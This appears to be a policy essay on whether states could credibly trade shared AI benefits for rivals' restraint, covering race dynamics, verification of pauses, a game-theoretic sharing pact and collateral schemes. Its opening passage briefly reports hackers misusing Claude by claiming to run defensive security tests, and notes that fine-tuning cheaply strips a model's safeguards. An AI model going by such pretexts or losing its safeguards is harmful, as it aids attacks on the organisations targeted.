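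Recent experience suggests that a supplier's ability to stop misuse depends largely on who runs the model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations by telling it that it was helping with defensive security tests. The company noticed the activity and closed the accounts. It could have done neither if the hackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

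Scher and colleagues favour another approach, which is to separate permitted from forbidden AI by date and scale. This boundary is easier to define, but today's general models already have some dangerous uses, and people will find more.

The owner of a particular system could test whether it is safe to share by giving specialists several months to extract dangerous help from it. If it helped them no more than ordinary software and a good library would, sharing it would be reasonably safe. The result would apply only to that version, and a determined engineer might still prove it wrong, as was also true of the confidence in denatured fuel in 1946.

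### Whether coming first brings a lasting advantage

If the first country to build very powerful AI could keep its lead permanently, a rival would need enormous compensation for coming second. Patell and Guest describe how a small lead might grow as AI systems help to build better ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing the best human scientists in every field. Half of that progress comes in the last three months.

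So far, however, followers have kept fairly close. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first similar reasoning model. AI Frontiers mentions reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips into China and says Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable ones. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, a figure Gan calculated from the scenario's assumptions rather than measured.

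A technical lead also might not bring lasting power. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to reduce the damage from retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest are not at all sure that AI will make this possible. But a rival that feared being dominated might act before anyone knew whether its fear was justified.

Researchers could learn more by tracking how many months followers lag behind the leader on the same independent tests, and whether the lag grows as AI does more of the research. A lag that stayed at a few months would be evidence against a lasting advantage. It would not be conclusive, because past lags may be a poor guide to what would happen with superintelligence, which AI Frontiers concedes might give its creator a lasting lead.

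### Whether the benefits can arrive soon enough

A country that accepts such a promise starts giving up the benefits of developing AI on the day it stops. It could get access to existing models the same day, but the countries that most need help are often the least able to use them. Chesterman notes that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion have no internet connection. They would first need power lines and cables, which take years to build.

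AI companies' revenue is also a poor guide to what a recipient would gain. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard reported in 2025 that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in eleven Danish occupations, although many of the workers used them. AI has improved greatly since they collected their data, so the effect may be larger now. The finding still shows that a product can sell very well for some time before it makes much difference to its users' incomes.

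China would be harder to compensate than most countries because it already has good models. A share in future AI systems might be worth much more to it, but China, like the countries that hoped for seabed royalties, would be waiting for income from something that does not yet exist. The wait would be longer if the agreement also slowed the development of those systems.

The promisor could test what early access is worth by giving one country's hospitals and tax offices free use of its best models for two years. It could compare their results with those of similar institutions elsewhere and publish the comparison before asking for anything in return. If the benefit were several times what the country might gain from its own AI programme, prompt access could plausibly compensate it for restraint. The trial would provide useful evidence about middle-sized countries, but not about what a great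 power would want in return for holding back a military technology.

### Whether governments can promise what companies own

In 1946 the American government owned the bomb plants it proposed to place under international control, whereas AI belongs mainly to companies. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. Chesterman found that the American government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in 2021, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. He argues that AI is moving economic power, and increasingly political power, from governments to companies.

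The American government may not want to make such a promise either. Chatham House argues that the government has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, since it can regulate the industry at home.

Governments can nevertheless obtain a share of private wealth by taxing it, or by bargaining for it when a company needs their money or permission. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had already awarded. It has also claimed a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales in China, which require its permission.

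Passing the money to foreigners is harder, because Congress would have to approve the payments and a later Congress could end them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* discusses why Washington might share financial gains or monitored access to private models, and sharing either would require the companies' consent or a law compelling them to share. A company could sign its own contract with a foreign government, but it could not promise that Washington would allow the exports or restrain US armed forces. Both the company and the US government would probably have to sign a serious offer.

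A law that sent a fixed part of AI revenue abroad and survived a change of government would be strong evidence that such promises can last. The American tax on seabed mining of 1980 might have set a precedent, but no mine opened, so nobody learned whether Congress would have handed over the money.

### Whether a rival can verify restraint

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a deal with China doesn't have to wait for futuristic technology, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies.

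AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes what auditors inside a company could check. A government could, for example, require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that others can inspect, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors would have to establish how each company was using its chips, since the same chips can do all three jobs.

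Chatham House is more pessimistic and says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. American governments have had similar worries. Wasil and colleagues write that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. They also note that Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Inspectors had successfully checked the nuclear weapons covered by the treaty for years, so the problem was political rather than technical.

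Inspectors would have to examine the AI systems they knew about and make sure no others existed, which Patell and Guest treat as separate tasks. To find hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout a country. A government might reasonably fear what else they would learn, as Stalin probably did.

Detection is useful only if there is time to respond. In Gan's scenario, two rivals pause with one six months behind the other, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months because of its added computing power. The leader must therefore monitor more closely as time passes, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Halving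 the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Those figures are illustrations based on assumed costs and benefits. They also leave out the risk of inspectors exposing military secrets, which would make agreement harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement relying only on verification could become unstable if a country could gain an advantage by suddenly abandoning it. Chips that enforced the limits themselves might help, but Patell and Guest report that the technology could take several years to develop.

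The United States and China could test the auditors before relying on them. Each could let a joint team audit one company while another team tried to hide a training run of an agreed size. If the auditors usually found it within weeks, a pause would look practical. If they took seven months, that might still be soon enough early in the pause that Gan describes, but two years into it a cheating follower would have caught up before the auditors found the run. This test would cover only known companies, so the search for secret data centres would need a separate test.

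### A bargain that could enforce itself

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents shared benefits mainly as an incentive for countries that are not at the forefront of AI. Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could also use them to keep a competitor out of a race. In their 2022 model, the laggard gives up pursuing one very powerful technology, and the leader shares others in return.

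The model has two countries, and the leader starts a certain number of discoveries ahead. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs money.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both countries.
3. Any new discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", the breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains something in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss in every later period.
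4. If the race is still on, the leader decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Ordinary discoveries also have value. If only one country has a discovery, it gets the full benefit, and if both countries have it, each gets half.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the laggard's knowledge grows while the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard does any research, or the leader withholds a discovery it owes, the pact ends permanently and both countries go back to pursuing their own interests, which usually means a race.

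The pact can enforce itself because the laggard keeps its ability to compete. If the leader stopped sharing, the laggard would be as close behind as when the pact began. The leader might then lose the race, and even if it won, it would suffer from the laggard's accidents. If the laggard cheated, it would lose a free supply of technology and have to pay for its own research.

Cash payments lack this protection. A laggard that takes money and does no research falls further behind each year, so the leader has less and less reason to pay. If the laggard can foresee when the payments will stop, it will start racing before then, and the leader, expecting this, will stop paying even sooner. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so the two sides never make the deal. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only payments work, but sharing technology works better when ordinary discoveries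 come quickly and the final breakthrough is probably far away.

A larger gap makes the laggard keener on a deal and the leader less keen. In one example, research costs 1 per period, and an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period in total. Winning the race brings 1 per period, and losing it costs 4. Research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone would need 25 periods on average to reach it.

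| Leader's head start | What the leader prefers | What the laggard prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | To share, because it could easily lose | To race, because it could easily win | Race |
| 2 discoveries | To share | To accept | Pact |
| 3 or more | To race, because it will probably win anyway | To accept | Race |

When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails whatever the gap between the two countries, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make agreement easier. The gap does not always have to be moderate, though. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a country far enough behind gives up without being promised a share. Both countries race at any gap if those discoveries are worth a great deal.

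The pact can sometimes survive poor monitoring. A laggard that researches in secret still bears the cost of the research and may cause an accident that exposes it, so cheating may not be worthwhile. If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share them on a fixed schedule. Such a deal may still collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

The model leaves out third countries, war, sabotage, changes of government, and the choice between working quickly and working safely. Stafford and Trager offer the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example, but in several of the best-documented cases, civil technology seems to have mattered less than alliances and threats. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also suggests that the incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next country. Nobody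 knows whether the present gap is suitable for an agreement, because a lead of six months might correspond to one of the model's discoveries or to five.

Most importantly, the model includes no sharing after the breakthrough. The leader keeps the prize, and the laggard accepts an indefinite loss because it receives ordinary technology beforehand. The model therefore supports a steady exchange that begins now, but it gives no reason to believe a promise to share the wealth of transformative AI later.

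### Data centres, shares and instalments

Dennis and colleagues list three kinds of benefit (resources, profits and access), and a leader could use any of them to make its promise more believable.

To share resources, the leader could build data centres in the recipient's country, as American companies are doing in Abu Dhabi. If the leader broke its promise, the recipient could seize the machines. But building there would expose the chips, and any models stored on them, to theft, and the recipient might use the chips to train models it had promised not to build. The data centres would also quickly lose value as collateral. If the leader's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a data centre that started with a tenth of that power would have 2.5 per cent of it after a year and 0.6 per cent after two, unless the leader kept adding chips.

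Patell and Guest suggest putting the leader's property at risk. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips would stay there indefinitely, so the United States could not wait to get them back and then cheat.

But the chips would have to be worth more to the United States than what it could gain by cheating. Patell and Guest accept that this might be impossible, because powerful AI could make today's large sums trivial. The United States might also take the chips back by force. It would also be hard to find a host that both Washington and Beijing trusted and that could resist pressure from either.

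Profits could be shared through company shares held in trust. A trustee would pass on the dividends as long as inspectors confirmed the recipient's restraint. Large holdings of this kind are possible, since a nonprofit foundation held about 26 per cent of OpenAI after the company reorganised in October 2025. Shares would give the recipient part of the company's growth without a yearly vote in Congress. But a 2 per cent stake in a $1 trillion company, worth $20 billion on paper, might pay no dividend for years. The company's home government could also freeze the payments or tax them away. If the wealth from AI went mainly to other companies, the recipient would miss most of it.

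Shares would also give the recipient a financial interest in the race it had agreed to leave. The recipient would profit if the company developed AI faster, and a pause that applied to everyone might reduce the value of the shares.

The supplier could grant access one month at a time, after inspectors had confirmed the recipient's restraint. Neither side could lose much in a single month, and the recipient could run the same set of tasks each time to check that the supplier had not substituted a weaker model. But using the service would reveal a good deal about the recipient's government and industry to the supplier, and the recipient might train its own models on the answers. Regular access would not prove that the supplier had good intentions, because, as Patell and Guest point out, an aggressive leader would willingly provide it while waiting to become dominant.

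Under a schedule closer to Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader would release each model for download twelve months after first using it. The recipient could keep the models it had received even if the leader later stopped releasing new ones. But the leader could never recall a model that proved dangerous, and the recipient would have to be confident that the leader was not using a newer model than the ones it had declared.
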